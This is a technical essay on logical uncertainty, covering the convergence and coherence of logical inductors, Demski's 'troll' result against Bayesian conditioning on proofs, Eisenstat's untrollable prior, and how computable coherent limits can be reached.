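As described, the trader breaks the rule that orders must vary continuously with prices, since it buys a whole share at 39.9 cents and nothing at 40.1. Garrabrant and colleagues fix this in the full proof by replacing the sharp thresholds with gradual ones. At 40 cents or less, the trader buys whatever part of a share it doesn't already own. Between 40 and 45 cents it buys only a fraction of that part, and the fraction shrinks evenly to zero at 45. It does nothing between 45 and 55 cents. Between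 55 and 60 cents it sells a growing part of what it owns, and at 60 cents or more it sells everything. For example, if the trader owns 0.6 of a share and the price is 42.5 cents, it buys half of the missing 0.4, or 0.2 of a share.

Keeping H between 0 and 1 also limits the risk. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader without this restriction that buys 10 shares at a low price and sells them at a high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. If it buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, it is $2 ahead after the first batch. In the worlds where the shares are worthless, it is $38 down while holding the second batch and $378 down while holding the third. Every batch makes a profit, but the possible losses grow without limit, so this trader does not exploit the market.

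With H limited, the accounts are simple. The careful trader makes every purchase at least 5 cents below 50 cents and every sale at least 5 cents above. If V_n is the total number of shares it has bought and sold by day n, then

cash on day n ≥ $0.05 × V_n − $0.50,

where the last term covers the one share it may still be holding. Every time the price drops below 40 cents H becomes 1, and every time it rises above 60 cents H becomes 0, so V_n grows without limit and the cash grows with it. The ramps reduce the guaranteed profit on a full swing from 20 cents to 10, which is still enough. A program can also write the strategy out quickly, because the formula for day n consists of n copies of three short definitions.

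The proof uses no theorem of Γ and assumes nothing about when theorems appear, so it holds for every deductive process, including one whose operator looks at yesterday's prices before choosing today's theorems.

### What convergence leaves open

The proof limits the number of swings for the particular algorithm in the previous section, but it never gives a date by which the swings end. The combined trader always makes less than $1 and loses at most $2 on its other members, so the weighted gains of any one member stay below $3. If the swing trader is number k on the list and has a budget of $1, its weight is 1/2^(k+1). It makes 10 cents a swing, so the price can make at most roughly 30 × 2^(k+1) swings after day k. A program can calculate this enormous number, but not when the last swing will happen. The previous section showed that even for theorems, no program can bound the waiting time.

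Convergence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A reasoner who assigns 0.5 to every sentence forever passes the test, even though she never distinguishes theorems from refutable sentences. Two reasoners whose probabilities both converge may settle on 0.9 and 0.6 for Con(PA), since the proof doesn't require their limits to agree.

### A reasoner who conditions on what she sees proved

The requirement is weak, but conditioning, the most natural way of learning from proofs, fails it. When a sentence turns out to be true, a reasoner who conditions discards every possibility in which it is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

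Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to each of the sentences A, B, C, D and E, and regards them as independent. Then somebody proves A→B ("if A, then B"). She discards the case in which A is true and B is false, which had probability 1/4. That leaves 1/4 for "A and B" and 1/2 for "not A", so the probability of A is now (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. Each further proven consequence of A, such as C or D, halves the odds of A again. A proof that another sentence implies A, such as E→A, doubles the odds, because it removes half of the cases in which A is false.

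| Newly proved | Odds for A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 1/2 |
| A→B | 1 to 2 | 1/3 |
| A→C | 1 to 4 | 1/5 |
| A→D | 1 to 8 | 1/9 |
| E→A, F→A and G→A | 1 to 1 | 1/2 |
| three more implications into A | 8 to 1 | 8/9 |

Each step looks sensible. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), Abram Demski compares each one to a loss of confidence in the axiom of choice. People may reasonably become less confident in the axiom when they learn of the Banach–Tarski theorem, which uses it to prove that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size.

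But the implications need not reflect any real connection between A and B. If B is a theorem, then A→B is a theorem for any A. If the reasoner learned B itself, her probability for A would return to 1/2, because B implies A→B and she considers B irrelevant to A. Her probability changed only because she learned the weaker fact, A→B, first. A process that publishes every theorem will eventually publish B and cancel the effect, but by then it may have published ten more implications from A.

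### Demski's theorem

Demski proved that the trouble is general. His "troll" is someone who never shows the reasoner anything false, but chooses which theorems she sees and in what order. The simpler of his two results, whose proof he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, makes these assumptions about the reasoner's starting probabilities P and the way she learns:

- A program computes P.
- P is propositionally coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not". It need not respect arithmetic.
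- P is weakly non-dogmatic, meaning that it gives no theorem of PA probability 0.
- When she sees a proof of t, she replaces P(x) with P(x | t) = P(x and t)/P(t).

Then, for any sentence x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a troll can choose theorems of PA that push the probability of x as low or as high as it likes.

The proof starts from the fact that no program that always stops can answer "yes" to every theorem of PA and "no" to every sentence that PA refutes, whatever it answers on independent sentences. Suppose a program S could do this. Gödel's self-reference technique gives a sentence σ that is equivalent in PA to "S answers no to σ". If S answers "no", PA can prove σ by following the run of S step by step, so S has answered "no" to a theorem. If S answers "yes", PA can refute σ in the same way, so S has answered "yes" to a refutable sentence.

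It follows that there is always a theorem t with P(t | x) ≤ 1/2. Otherwise, given x, every theorem would have probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence, being the negation of a theorem, would have probability below 1/2. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by computing P.

The troll searches for such a t and shows the reasoner a proof of x→t, which is a theorem because t is one. Learning x→t rules out at least half of the probability of x, because "x and (x→t)" is equivalent to "x and t". It rules out none of the probability of "not x", because x→t is true whenever x is false. The odds for x therefore fall by at least half. The reasoner's new probabilities satisfy the same assumptions as the old ones, so the troll can repeat the process. To raise the probability of x, it does the same to "not x".

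In Demski's main theorem, the reasoner conditions on "t is provable" instead of on t itself. He had proposed this kind of learning so that a reasoner who plans ahead would approve in advance of her response to a proof. The theorem also requires P to be coherent with respect to GLS, a logic of provability that includes the principle "if x is provable, then x" and whose consequences a program can check. The troll can lower the probability of x if P gives "x is not refutable" a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and can raise it if the same is true of "x is provable". Demski concludes that, whatever sequence of theorems the reasoner was going to see, a troll can insert extra ones so that the probability of some sentence never settles.

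In round n of the schedule, the troll takes the first n sentences that it can still move in both directions, halves the odds of each at least n times, and then doubles them at least n times. Between rounds it lets the ordinary theorems through, so it doesn't have to suppress anything. Some sentences remain movable forever, because otherwise a program could wait for each sentence to get stuck and use where it stuck to tell theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. The probability of a sentence that stays movable comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 again and again. The same schedule defeats the reasoner who conditions on t directly.

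Only sentences that PA never decides have probabilities that swing for ever, but Demski points out that the troll can also move the probabilities of sentences that PA will later prove or refute. A reasoner may therefore be almost certain of a sentence just before it is refuted. This can happen even without a troll, because a reasoner who chooses which proofs to look for next can come across them in a misleading order.

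Demski returned to both parts of the theorem within weeks. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016) argues that much weaker trolls are dangerous too, because the argument doesn't depend on halving the odds. A troll that could find only theorems that cut the odds by a tenth would need seven of them to halve the odds. *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016) calls GLS-coherence a "highly questionable" model of bounded rationality. That makes the main theorem less interesting, but the simpler result still counts against conditioning because it doesn't involve GLS.

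Convergence therefore requires giving up one of the four assumptions. Logical inductors give up the last one. Their prices depend on traders, so if a troll moved a price up and down, the swing trader would profit until the price stopped responding to the troll.

### Eisenstat's repair

Demski also reports a suggestion from a discussion at MIRI, that the reasoner goes wrong by ignoring where her information comes from. If a friend takes ten red balls out of a pit, it matters whether he was picking at random or looking for red ones. Sam Eisenstat found a way to build the source into the starting probabilities, which *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) sets out. The reasoner imagines that a lottery produces the stream of announced theorems:

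1. Give every sentence φ a positive weight μ(φ), so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Draw a sentence at random according to the weights and write it down.
3. Draw again. If the new sentence contradicts the list so far, as a truth table can show, throw it away and redraw. Otherwise add it to the list. Continue for ever.
4. The probability of φ is the chance that φ appears somewhere on the list.
5. When the deductive process announces its nth theorem t, condition on "the nth sentence on the list is t".

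The first four steps are a simplified form of a prior that Demski proposed in 2012, and the fifth is new. A program can calculate the probabilities to any accuracy, because after enough draws either φ or its negation has almost certainly appeared.

To see the difference, return to A, B, C and D. Suppose μ gives 3/12 each to A and "not A", 1/12 each to B, C, D and their negations, and a negligible amount to everything else. The process announces A→B. The draws that can now affect A are A, "not A", B and "not B", with weights in the ratio 3 : 3 : 1 : 1. With probability 3/8 A comes first. With probability 1/8 B comes first, and then A still has an even chance. In the other cases A is false, so the probability of A is 3/8 + 1/16 = 7/16. The same reasoning gives the later entries:

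| Implications from A announced | Conditioning on the implication | Conditioning on its announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

For the ordinary reasoner, each implication eliminates half of the ways A could be true. In Eisenstat's model, A is still undecided, and an announcement lowers its probability only by adding ways for a later draw to rule it out. As long as the announcements have not decided A, it could be the next sentence drawn, so its probability is at least μ(A). Its probability is also at most 1 − μ(not A), because not A could be drawn next instead. In the example, the troll cannot push the probability of A below 1/4, however many implications it publishes.

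This keeps the swings within a band, but showing that they die out takes a further argument. The one below uses a shortcut from a reader's comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Let Φ be a finite set of sentences that contains A and is large enough that the sentences outside it have a total weight below μ(A)/200. Then the chance of drawing an outside sentence before A is less than 1/200. Once A is drawn, it is settled, because it either goes on the list or contradicts it. So draws from Φ alone settle A with probability greater than 199/200.

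A set of m sentences has at most 2^m combinations of truth values, and announcements can rule out combinations but never restore them, so after some day they rule out no more combinations for Φ. From then on, the chances in the race among the members of Φ stay the same, and a new theorem can affect A only through the small chance of an outside draw. The probability of A therefore never again moves by as much as one percentage point. The same argument works for any margin, so the probability settles.

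The order in which the process announces theorems doesn't affect which combinations it eventually rules out, so the limit depends only on which theorems it eventually announces. The convergence proof for logical inductors shows that the prices settle under every order of publication, but it doesn't show that they settle on the same values each time.

### What the repair costs

Very few sentences have a narrow band. The weights add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can weigh more than 1 per cent each. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), Demski's hand-drawn presentation of the result, objects that for any margin ε all but finitely many sentences can still swing between ε and 1 − ε. Each of them settles eventually, but a troll may first drive it back and forth many times. The objection is fair, because a floor of one in a billion is little help to anyone who needs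 usable opinions about a conjecture in the meantime.

The reasoner is also slow to learn from patterns. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that however many theorems she has seen, she expects the next ones to be drawn at random from the same fixed distribution. Even after a troll has shown her a thousand implications from A in a row, she doesn't expect another. She could also watch a program output 0, 1 or 2 on a million inputs without becoming much more confident that it will do so on the next.

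Both faults come from a false picture of mathematics. Eisenstat's reasoner treats each sentence as open until a draw decides it, but the theorems of PA already follow from the axioms. The reasoner expects the process to decide every sentence eventually, even Con(PA), which a process that publishes theorems of PA will never decide. It also gives little weight to implausible consequences, which mathematicians take seriously as evidence because a hypothesis with many of them usually does deserve less belief. Eisenstat's prior is best understood as a proof that Bayesian conditioning and convergence are compatible. Demski himself still described logical induction as the gold standard for logical uncertainty.

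### Why convergence "with probability 1" gives no protection

Lévy's upward theorem seems to contradict Demski's. It states that if someone conditions on a growing body of evidence, her probability for any given event converges with probability 1. If the evidence eventually settles whether the event occurs, her probability goes to 1 when it does and to 0 when it doesn't. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* (2022) discusses a related family of theorems, which Bayesians rely on to argue that differences in starting opinions disappear in the long run.

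The guarantee holds "with probability 1" only according to the reasoner's own starting probabilities. For someone who believes that a coin is fair, any particular run of n tosses has probability 1/2^n, so every particular infinite sequence has probability 0. A guarantee that allows exceptions with total probability 0 could therefore fail on any one of these sequences. *Pride and Probability* reports Kelly's 1996 objection that there can even be uncountably many exceptions.

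This may not worry someone who watches a coin, as long as the tosses really are random. But the mathematical reasoner sees theorems in one particular order, which a program produces and a troll may have designed. In the earlier example, the three implications from A and the three into A had a joint starting probability of 1/8. That is 1/16 for A, B, C and D all being true, plus 1/16 for A, E, F and G all being false. Each further pair of implications, one from A and one into A, halves the total. If the troll continues forever, its announcements together have starting probability 0, and Lévy's theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

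A troll can prevent convergence only if the joint probability of its announcements goes to zero. Let T_n be the conjunction of the first n announcements. The probability of A after n announcements is P(A and T_n)/P(T_n). Neither the numerator nor the denominator can increase as n grows, so both converge, and if the denominator has a positive limit, the fraction converges too. A prior that gave positive probability to all the theorems of PA together would therefore converge whatever the order of proofs. Demski's result implies that no computable, propositionally coherent prior gives them positive probability.

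In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (2025), Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando defend the philosophical importance of convergence theorems for reasoners whose starting probabilities a program can compute. Their earlier paper, *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024), states the suspicion they want to answer, which is that a Bayesian may be certain her opinions will converge to the truth only because she has arbitrarily put all the cases where they don't into a set she gives probability 0.

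They answer that, for computable reasoners, the evidence streams that guarantee convergence to the truth are exactly the algorithmically random ones. A stream is algorithmically random if no program could detect regularities in it beyond those the reasoner's probabilities lead her to expect. As Zaffora Blando explains, nobody can predict such a stream from one observation to the next, but over the long run it obeys statistical laws, such as having stable frequencies. The exceptions would look suspicious to someone with the reasoner's starting opinions, so they are not arbitrary.

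This is a good defence of Bayesian learning from coins and experiments, but it makes the problem look worse for mathematics. A deductive process is a program, and a program's output is algorithmically random for a reasoner only if she gives that whole infinite stream a positive probability from the start. She would therefore need to have put some weight on the exact program that publishes the theorems. A troll that computes her current probabilities before choosing each theorem can ensure that she has put no weight on the troll's program.

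## Checking that the limit is a probability distribution

The reasoner who gives every sentence a probability of 0.5 forever passes the convergence test, but her limits are inconsistent with one another. The next test is therefore whether the limits of different sentences together form a probability distribution.

### The conditions and what follows from them

Write P for the limit P_∞. The limit is coherent with respect to Γ if it meets three conditions:

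- If Γ proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If Γ refutes φ, then P(φ) = 0.
- If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Hutter and colleagues show that the condition on refutable sentences follows from the other two. The sentences φ and "not φ" exclude each other, and "φ or not φ" is a theorem, so P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1. If Γ refutes φ, then "not φ" has probability 1, so φ has probability 0. Checking this condition separately is still useful because a refuted sentence with a positive probability is easy to spot.

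The law that forced certainty about a digit of π in the first section also follows. Suppose Γ proves "if φ, then ψ". Then Γ proves that φ and "not ψ" are not both true, so

P(φ or not ψ) = P(φ) + P(not ψ) = P(φ) + 1 − P(ψ).

The left side is at most 1, so P(φ) ≤ P(ψ). If Γ proves that φ and ψ are equivalent, the law applies in both directions, so their probabilities are equal.

The conditions do not determine the probability of "φ and ψ" from the probabilities of φ and ψ. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, give the exact bounds, which Maurice Fréchet worked out in 1935. If P(φ) = 0.7 and P(ψ) = 0.6, then "φ and ψ" can have any probability from 0.3 to 0.6, and "φ or ψ" any from 0.7 to 1. No formula that uses only the two probabilities can be right for every conjunction. If φ and "not φ" both have probability 1/2, such a formula would give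 "φ and φ" and "φ and not φ" the same probability, but the first must have probability 1/2 and the second 0. A designer who computes conjunctions by multiplying, for example, will not get a coherent limit.

Two sentences about consistency are the running example. Let C1 be Con(PA), and let C2 be "PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom is consistent". C2 implies C1, because a contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in the larger theory. The completions of PA therefore fall into three groups: those where C1 is false, those where C1 is true but C2 is false, and those where both are true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, applied to PA and to the larger theory, shows that the first two groups are not empty. A coherent limit might give the groups weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Then P(C1) = 0.9, P(C2) = 0.7 and P(C1 but not C2) = 0.2.

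All three conditions refer to what Γ proves, not to what is true. Gaifman and Snir instead give probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of pure arithmetic, which include C1 and C2. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) explains why no computable belief sequence could converge to these probabilities. A formula of arithmetic can define the limit of any such sequence, but Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences. The paper therefore restates the conditions in terms of provability in PA.

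### From sentences to completions

With finitely many sentences, we can compute the weights directly from the probabilities, as in the example of C1 and C2. The general case is harder because there are infinitely many sentences and uncountably many completions. Each completion may have weight 0, as each infinite sequence of coin tosses does, so we have to assign weights to sets of completions.

Garrabrant and colleagues credit Gaifman with the theorem that every coherent assignment comes from such a weighting. Hutter and colleagues prove a version for a richer logic, and their argument carries over to completions of Γ:

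1. For each sentence φ, let [φ] be the set of completions in which φ is true. Then [φ and ψ] is the overlap of [φ] and [ψ], [φ or ψ] is their union, and [not φ] is everything outside [φ].
2. Give the set [φ] the weight P(φ). Two sentences might pick out the same set, so this could in principle give one set two weights. It doesn't, because sentences that are true in the same completions are provably equivalent. If Γ did not prove "if φ, then ψ", we could add φ and "not ψ" to Γ without contradiction. We could then go through all the other sentences, adding each one or its negation, and so reach a completion in which φ is true and ψ is false.
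3. If [φ] and [ψ] do not overlap, then Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, and the weights add by the third condition.
4. Weights must also add when infinitely many sets [φ_1], [φ_2], ..., no two of which overlap, together make up a set [φ]. In that case no completion makes φ true and all of φ_1, φ_2, ... false, so Γ contradicts this infinite list of claims. A proof of the contradiction is finite and uses only finitely many of them, say those up to φ_n. The sets [φ_1] to [φ_n] therefore already cover [φ], and all the later sets are empty. The infinite sum is really a finite one.
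5. Carathéodory's extension theorem states that weights with these properties extend in exactly one way to every set that we can build from the sets [φ] by repeatedly taking complements, and unions and overlaps of countably many sets.

Logicians call the principle behind step 4 compactness. In most of probability theory, additivity over infinitely many sets is an extra axiom that needs justifying. Here it follows from the fact that proofs are finite. *On the foundations of logic and probability, II. Modal probability spaces* (2026) proves a theorem of the same kind for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" without quantifiers.

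Conversely, any weighting of completions gives a coherent assignment, since theorems are true in all of them and mutually exclusive sentences are never true in the same completion. So a coherent limit is the same thing as a weighted mixture of completions. We can draw a completion at random from a coherent limit by going through the sentences in order and declaring each one true with its probability given the decisions so far.

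Step 5 also gives a weight to conditions that no single sentence expresses, such as "every axiom on this infinite list is true". Another example is the condition that 0 has a given property, 1 has it, 2 has it, and so on. The weight of this condition can be greater than the probability of the sentence "every number has the property". Such a difference is consistent with coherence but violates the Gaifman condition.

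### Limits that fail the test

The proof-searching process from the first section keeps every sentence at 0 until it finds a proof. Its limit violates only the addition condition. It obeys the law for implications, because if Γ proves both φ and "if φ, then ψ", it also proves ψ. But C1 and "not C1" both end at 0, while "C1 or not C1" ends at 1, so anyone can take tickets on C1 and "not C1" for free and be sure that one of them is worth $1.

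A designer might try to repair this by giving every sentence a probability of 0.5, then changing it to 1 if a proof appears and to 0 if a refutation does. The probabilities of each sentence and its negation would then add up to 1 in the limit. The table compares the two limits with the coherent one from the example above.

| Sentence | Waits at 0 | Waits at 0.5 | Coherent example |
|---|---|---|---|
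| 1+1=2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| not C1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C1 or not C1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C1 but not C2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The repair fails too. C2 and "C1 but not C2" can't both be true, and one of them is true exactly when C1 is, so their probabilities should add up to the probability of C1. But they add up to 1, while C1 has probability 0.5. A trader can sell one ticket on each of them for $1 in total and buy one on C1 for 50 cents. The payouts cancel in every completion, so the trader keeps 50 cents.

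Comparing sentences with their negations is therefore too weak a check, but comparing groups of three is enough. In its simplest form, the condition used in *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) requires that every contradiction has limiting probability 0 and that the limiting probabilities of three sentences sum to 1 whenever Γ proves that exactly one of them is true. Applying this to a theorem and two contradictions shows that the theorem has limiting probability 1. If φ and ψ exclude each other, the limiting probabilities of φ, ψ and "neither" sum to 1, and so do those of "φ or ψ", "neither" and a contradiction. Subtracting one sum from the other gives P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

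In the repaired process, "not C1", "C1 but not C2" and C2 total 1.5. One bad trio is enough to reject a process, but showing that a limit is coherent requires a proof, because there are always more trios to check.

### Why a logical inductor's limit is coherent

Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by their usual method, with one trader for each way in which the conditions could fail. Addition can fail in two directions, so there are four traders in all:

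| Failure in the limit | What the trader does each day |
|---|---|
| A theorem φ ends below 1 | Buy φ |
| A refutable φ ends above 0 | Sell φ |
| φ and ψ exclude each other, and "φ or ψ" ends too low | Buy "φ or ψ", sell φ and sell ψ |
| φ and ψ exclude each other, and "φ or ψ" ends too high | Buy φ, buy ψ and sell "φ or ψ" |

Suppose φ settles at 0.3, ψ at 0.4 and "φ or ψ" at 0.8, although Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true. The fourth trader buys φ and ψ for 70 cents and sells "φ or ψ" for 80. Its accounts for a single day are:

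| World | Worth of the shares bought | Owed on the share sold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | $0 | $0 | 10 cents |
| Only φ true | $1 | $1 | 10 cents |
| Only ψ true | $1 | $1 | 10 cents |

The trader makes 10 cents each time, whichever world is the right one, even if PA never proves or refutes φ or ψ.

The trader can start only once prices are close enough to their limits that the gap is there every day, and the deductive process has published enough theorems for a truth table to show that φ and ψ exclude each other. Until the process has published those theorems, worlds in which both sentences are true remain open. In such a world the third trader would lose money, because it would hold shares worth $1 and owe $2, while the fourth would not, because it would hold shares worth $2 and owe $1.

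Both things happen by some day s. One trader has the right value of s written into its program, just as one swing trader has the right thresholds. It makes no trades before day s, so it loses nothing before then. If each price is within a cent of its limit from that day on, the trader makes at least 7 cents a day, and its gains grow without bound. The size of its orders doesn't depend on the prices, so they satisfy the continuity rule. The trader therefore exploits the market, but no such trader can exploit a logical inductor. The arguments for the other three are the same.

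The proof depends on the prices converging. Otherwise, "φ or ψ" might be too expensive on some days and too cheap on others, and a trader that placed the same orders every day could lose on the cheap days what it had made on the expensive ones.

### Three reasons to want coherence

The usual argument for coherence is the Dutch book argument, which says that coherent probabilities protect an agent from sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Bruno de Finetti's version, which Hosni and Landes present for sentences, assumes that every bet is eventually settled, so that each ticket is worth either $1 or nothing.

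The economist Jean-Yves Jaffray studied what happens without this assumption. In his version, a ticket pays $1 only if the sentence follows from what people end up knowing, much as in a market that pays only on proof. The prices that avoid sure loss under this rule are belief functions, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed for cases where evidence supports a disjunction without supporting either part alone. Hosni and Landes describe an urn in which a third of the balls are red and the others are blue or green in unknown proportions. A belief function can assign 0 to "blue", 0 to "green" and 2/3 to "blue or green".

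The process that waits for proof converges to a belief function. If bets pay only on what Γ proves, its limiting prices equal what the tickets will pay, so nobody can make money from them. Avoiding sure loss therefore supports the conditions on theorems and refutable sentences under either rule, but it supports addition only if tickets on independent sentences have a value beyond what proofs can settle. Garrabrant and colleagues give them such a value by valuing a trader's holdings in worlds. This is a choice about how to score the reasoner, which the betting argument can't justify by itself.

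Conditional probabilities give a more practical reason. Mathematicians often ask what to expect if a further axiom ψ is true, and the usual way to calculate this is P(φ | ψ) = P(φ and ψ)/P(ψ). Hutter and colleagues show that if P is coherent and P(ψ) is above 0, the conditional probabilities are also coherent. If Γ and ψ together prove φ, then φ has conditional probability 1, because "φ and ψ" is equivalent to ψ.

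Incoherent limits can give absurd conditional probabilities. In the process that waits at 0.5, the sentences C1, "C1 and C2" and "C1 and not C2" all end at 0.5, so given C1, C2 and "not C2" each have probability 0.5/0.5 = 1. In the process that waits at 0, the ratio is 0/0. This is a good reason to require coherence if someone intends to add axioms later and use the ratio. It is a less convincing reason to require additivity in general, since we call the result absurd only because we already expect the probabilities of C2 and "not C2" to add up to 1.

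A third reason is that coherent probabilities have a clear meaning. They describe how the reasoner divides her confidence among the ways mathematics could be completed, and *Inductive Coherence* presents them as what she could reach by thinking forever. Addition should hold for independent sentences because every completion makes exactly one of C1 and "not C1" true, so their probabilities must sum to 1.

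How convincing this is depends on whether one regards the completions as real possibilities. Some mathematicians take this view of set theory, where the standard axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis, a claim about how many real numbers there are. Few would say the same of C1. Most believe that PA is consistent, so they think the completions in which C1 is false describe nothing that could have been the case. They can still accept the weighting as a record of what PA leaves open. But then 0.9 for C1 doesn't mean a one in ten chance that PA is inconsistent in the ordinary sense, which is that someone could write down a finite proof of a contradiction.

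This third reason seems the most important, because the betting argument relies on it. Valuing shares in C1 at $1 in some worlds and $0 in others already treats those worlds as the possibilities that count. Someone who rejects that view can reasonably prefer belief functions.

### Coherence under other logics

The conditions refer to what Γ proves, which depends on the rules of logic. *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty* (Jehle and Weatherson, 2012) defines probability functions for any logic. Under this definition, a sentence that entails everything has probability 0, and one that everything entails has probability 1. If p entails q, then P(p) ≤ P(q). For any p and q, P(p) + P(q) = P(p or q) + P(p and q). With classical logic these are the familiar laws of probability, but other logics give different ones.

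The most important alternative for mathematics is intuitionistic logic. Intuitionists hold that a proof of "φ or ψ" must provide a proof of φ or a proof of ψ, so they do not accept "φ or not φ" as a law. Jehle and Weatherson build intuitionistic probabilities by putting weights on states of information instead of on completions. A simple model has one state where nothing is established yet and two later states that it could develop into.

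| State | Weight | φ | not φ | φ or not φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing established | 0.5 | no | no | no |
| φ established | 0.3 | yes | no | yes |
| not φ established | 0.2 | no | yes | yes |

Here φ has probability 0.3, "not φ" has 0.2 and "φ or not φ" has 0.5. These probabilities add correctly, but intuitionists are giving "φ or not φ", a theorem of classical logic, a probability below 1. Jaffray's bettors could also price φ at 0.3 and "not φ" at 0.2, but they would price "φ or not φ" at 1, which keeps the classical theorem and gives up addition.

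The process that waits for proof fails the classical test, but it passes the intuitionistic one if it searches for proofs in Heyting arithmetic, which has the same axioms as PA with intuitionistic logic. Whenever Heyting arithmetic proves "φ or ψ", it proves φ or proves ψ. So if neither φ nor ψ has a proof, both end at 0, as does "φ or ψ", and the probabilities add. The limit satisfies all of Jehle and Weatherson's laws. There is also no longer a free ticket worth $1, because the process does not raise "C1 or not C1" to 1.

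Under the classical laws, learning A can never raise the probability of "if A, then B", but Jehle and Weatherson show that it can under the intuitionistic ones. Suppose an initial state with weight 0.9 can develop into either of two others: one with weight 0.1, where A and B are both established, and one with weight 0, where only A is. The initial state doesn't support "if A, then B", because it could still develop into the state with A alone. The conditional therefore has probability 0.1, and learning A raises it to 1. Jehle and Weatherson apply this result to perception, where A is "it appears that B", to defend the view that we can trust our eyes without first having evidence that they are reliable.

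Jehle and Weatherson also consider someone who isn't sure which logic is correct but is 95 per cent confident in classical logic. She can mix a classical probability function and an intuitionistic one in the ratio 95 to 5. The classical function obeys all the intuitionistic laws, because every intuitionistic entailment is also a classical one. The mixture therefore obeys the intuitionistic laws, but it need not obey the classical ones. If the intuitionistic function gives "C1 or not C1" a probability of 0, the mixture gives it 0.95, whereas the classical laws require 1. Jehle and Weatherson conclude that anyone with the slightest doubt about classical logic should have intuitionistic probabilities, and they call it wildly implausible that rationality requires having no doubt.

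A logical inductor cannot have this kind of doubt. If "C1 or not C1" stayed at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and make 5 cents on each. This would work even if the deductive process published nothing, because every open world has to respect the truth tables for "or" and "not". This way of scoring the doubter assumes what she doubts, so the proof that logical inductors have coherent limits is no evidence for classical logic.

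Other logics change the possible truth values. In Łukasiewicz's many-valued logic, a sentence can be true to any degree from 0 to 1, and a ticket on it pays that fraction of $1. Hosni and Landes report a general theorem by Jeff Paris that covers this case, Jaffray's and the classical one. It states that prices avoid sure loss exactly when they are a weighted mixture of the allowed assignments of truth values. Betting arguments therefore lead to mixtures in every case, but the assignments being mixed depend on the logic. Degrees of truth seem a poor fit for arithmetic, since a program either stops or doesn't.

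The limit is therefore a weighting of completions only if every sentence is either true or false, including those that nobody will ever prove or refute, and the reasoner is certain of classical logic as well as of Γ. A designer who doubts classical logic can still use the classical conditions by reading all the probabilities as conditional on that logic being correct, just as they are already conditional on the axioms of PA. The choice of logic matters only for sentences such as C1 that Heyting arithmetic leaves undecided. It makes no difference to digits of π or any other claim that a calculation can settle, because Heyting arithmetic also proves "φ or not φ" for these.

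## How computable a coherent limit can be

A coherent limit is a weighted mixture of completions, so the simplest way to reach one is to build a single completion and give it all the weight. A program can do this by making guesses that eventually become right. If it also makes random choices, it can reach coherent limits with probabilities between 0 and 1. But for a theory like PA, no program can both reach a coherent limit and compute, on each day, how far its probabilities are from that limit.

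### Building one completion by trial and error

Lindenbaum's construction lists all the sentences of the language as φ_1, φ_2, ... and goes through them in order, accepting each one unless Γ and the sentences already accepted refute it. The resulting set is consistent because any sentence that would cause a contradiction is rejected. It also decides every sentence. If φ is rejected, Γ and the sentences accepted before it imply "not φ", so "not φ" can never cause a contradiction and is accepted when its turn comes.

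A program can't follow this instruction directly, because it can't tell in general whether a refutation exists. But it can accept sentences provisionally and change its mind when it finds a contradiction. The logician Roberto Magari introduced procedures of this kind in the 1970s as a model of how mathematicians choose axioms by trial and error, and Amidei, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Trial and error mathematics*, study which completions they can reach. Each day the program does the following:

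1. Provisionally accept the next sentence on the list.
2. Search a little longer for contradictions among Γ and the accepted sentences.
3. If there is a contradiction, find the shortest opening stretch of the list that produces one, and reject the last sentence of that stretch.
4. Give every later sentence on the list a fresh chance.

Suppose the list begins with "the 87,653rd digit of π is even", "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" and C1, the sentence that PA is consistent. Suppose also that the digit is a 7.

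| What the program has found | Digit is even | Digit is a 7 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | accept | accept | accept |
| 7 is not even | accept | reject | accept |
| The digit, by calculation | reject | accept | accept |

The second sentence gets back in because the program had rejected it only for conflicting with the first.

Every decision eventually settles. Once the decisions on the first k − 1 sentences are final, if the kth sentence conflicts with them, the program eventually finds the contradiction and rejects the sentence for good. Otherwise, the program never rejects it again.

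We can also bound the number of revisions. If we write 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", the rows of the table become 111, 101 and 011, which are 7, 5 and 3 in binary. Each revision turns a 1 into a 0 and can turn 0s back into 1s only to the right of that digit, so the number always falls. The decisions on the first k sentences can therefore change at most 2^k − 1 times, or 1,023 times for the first ten sentences. But the program can't determine when the last revision has happened, because there may be fewer revisions than the bound allows.

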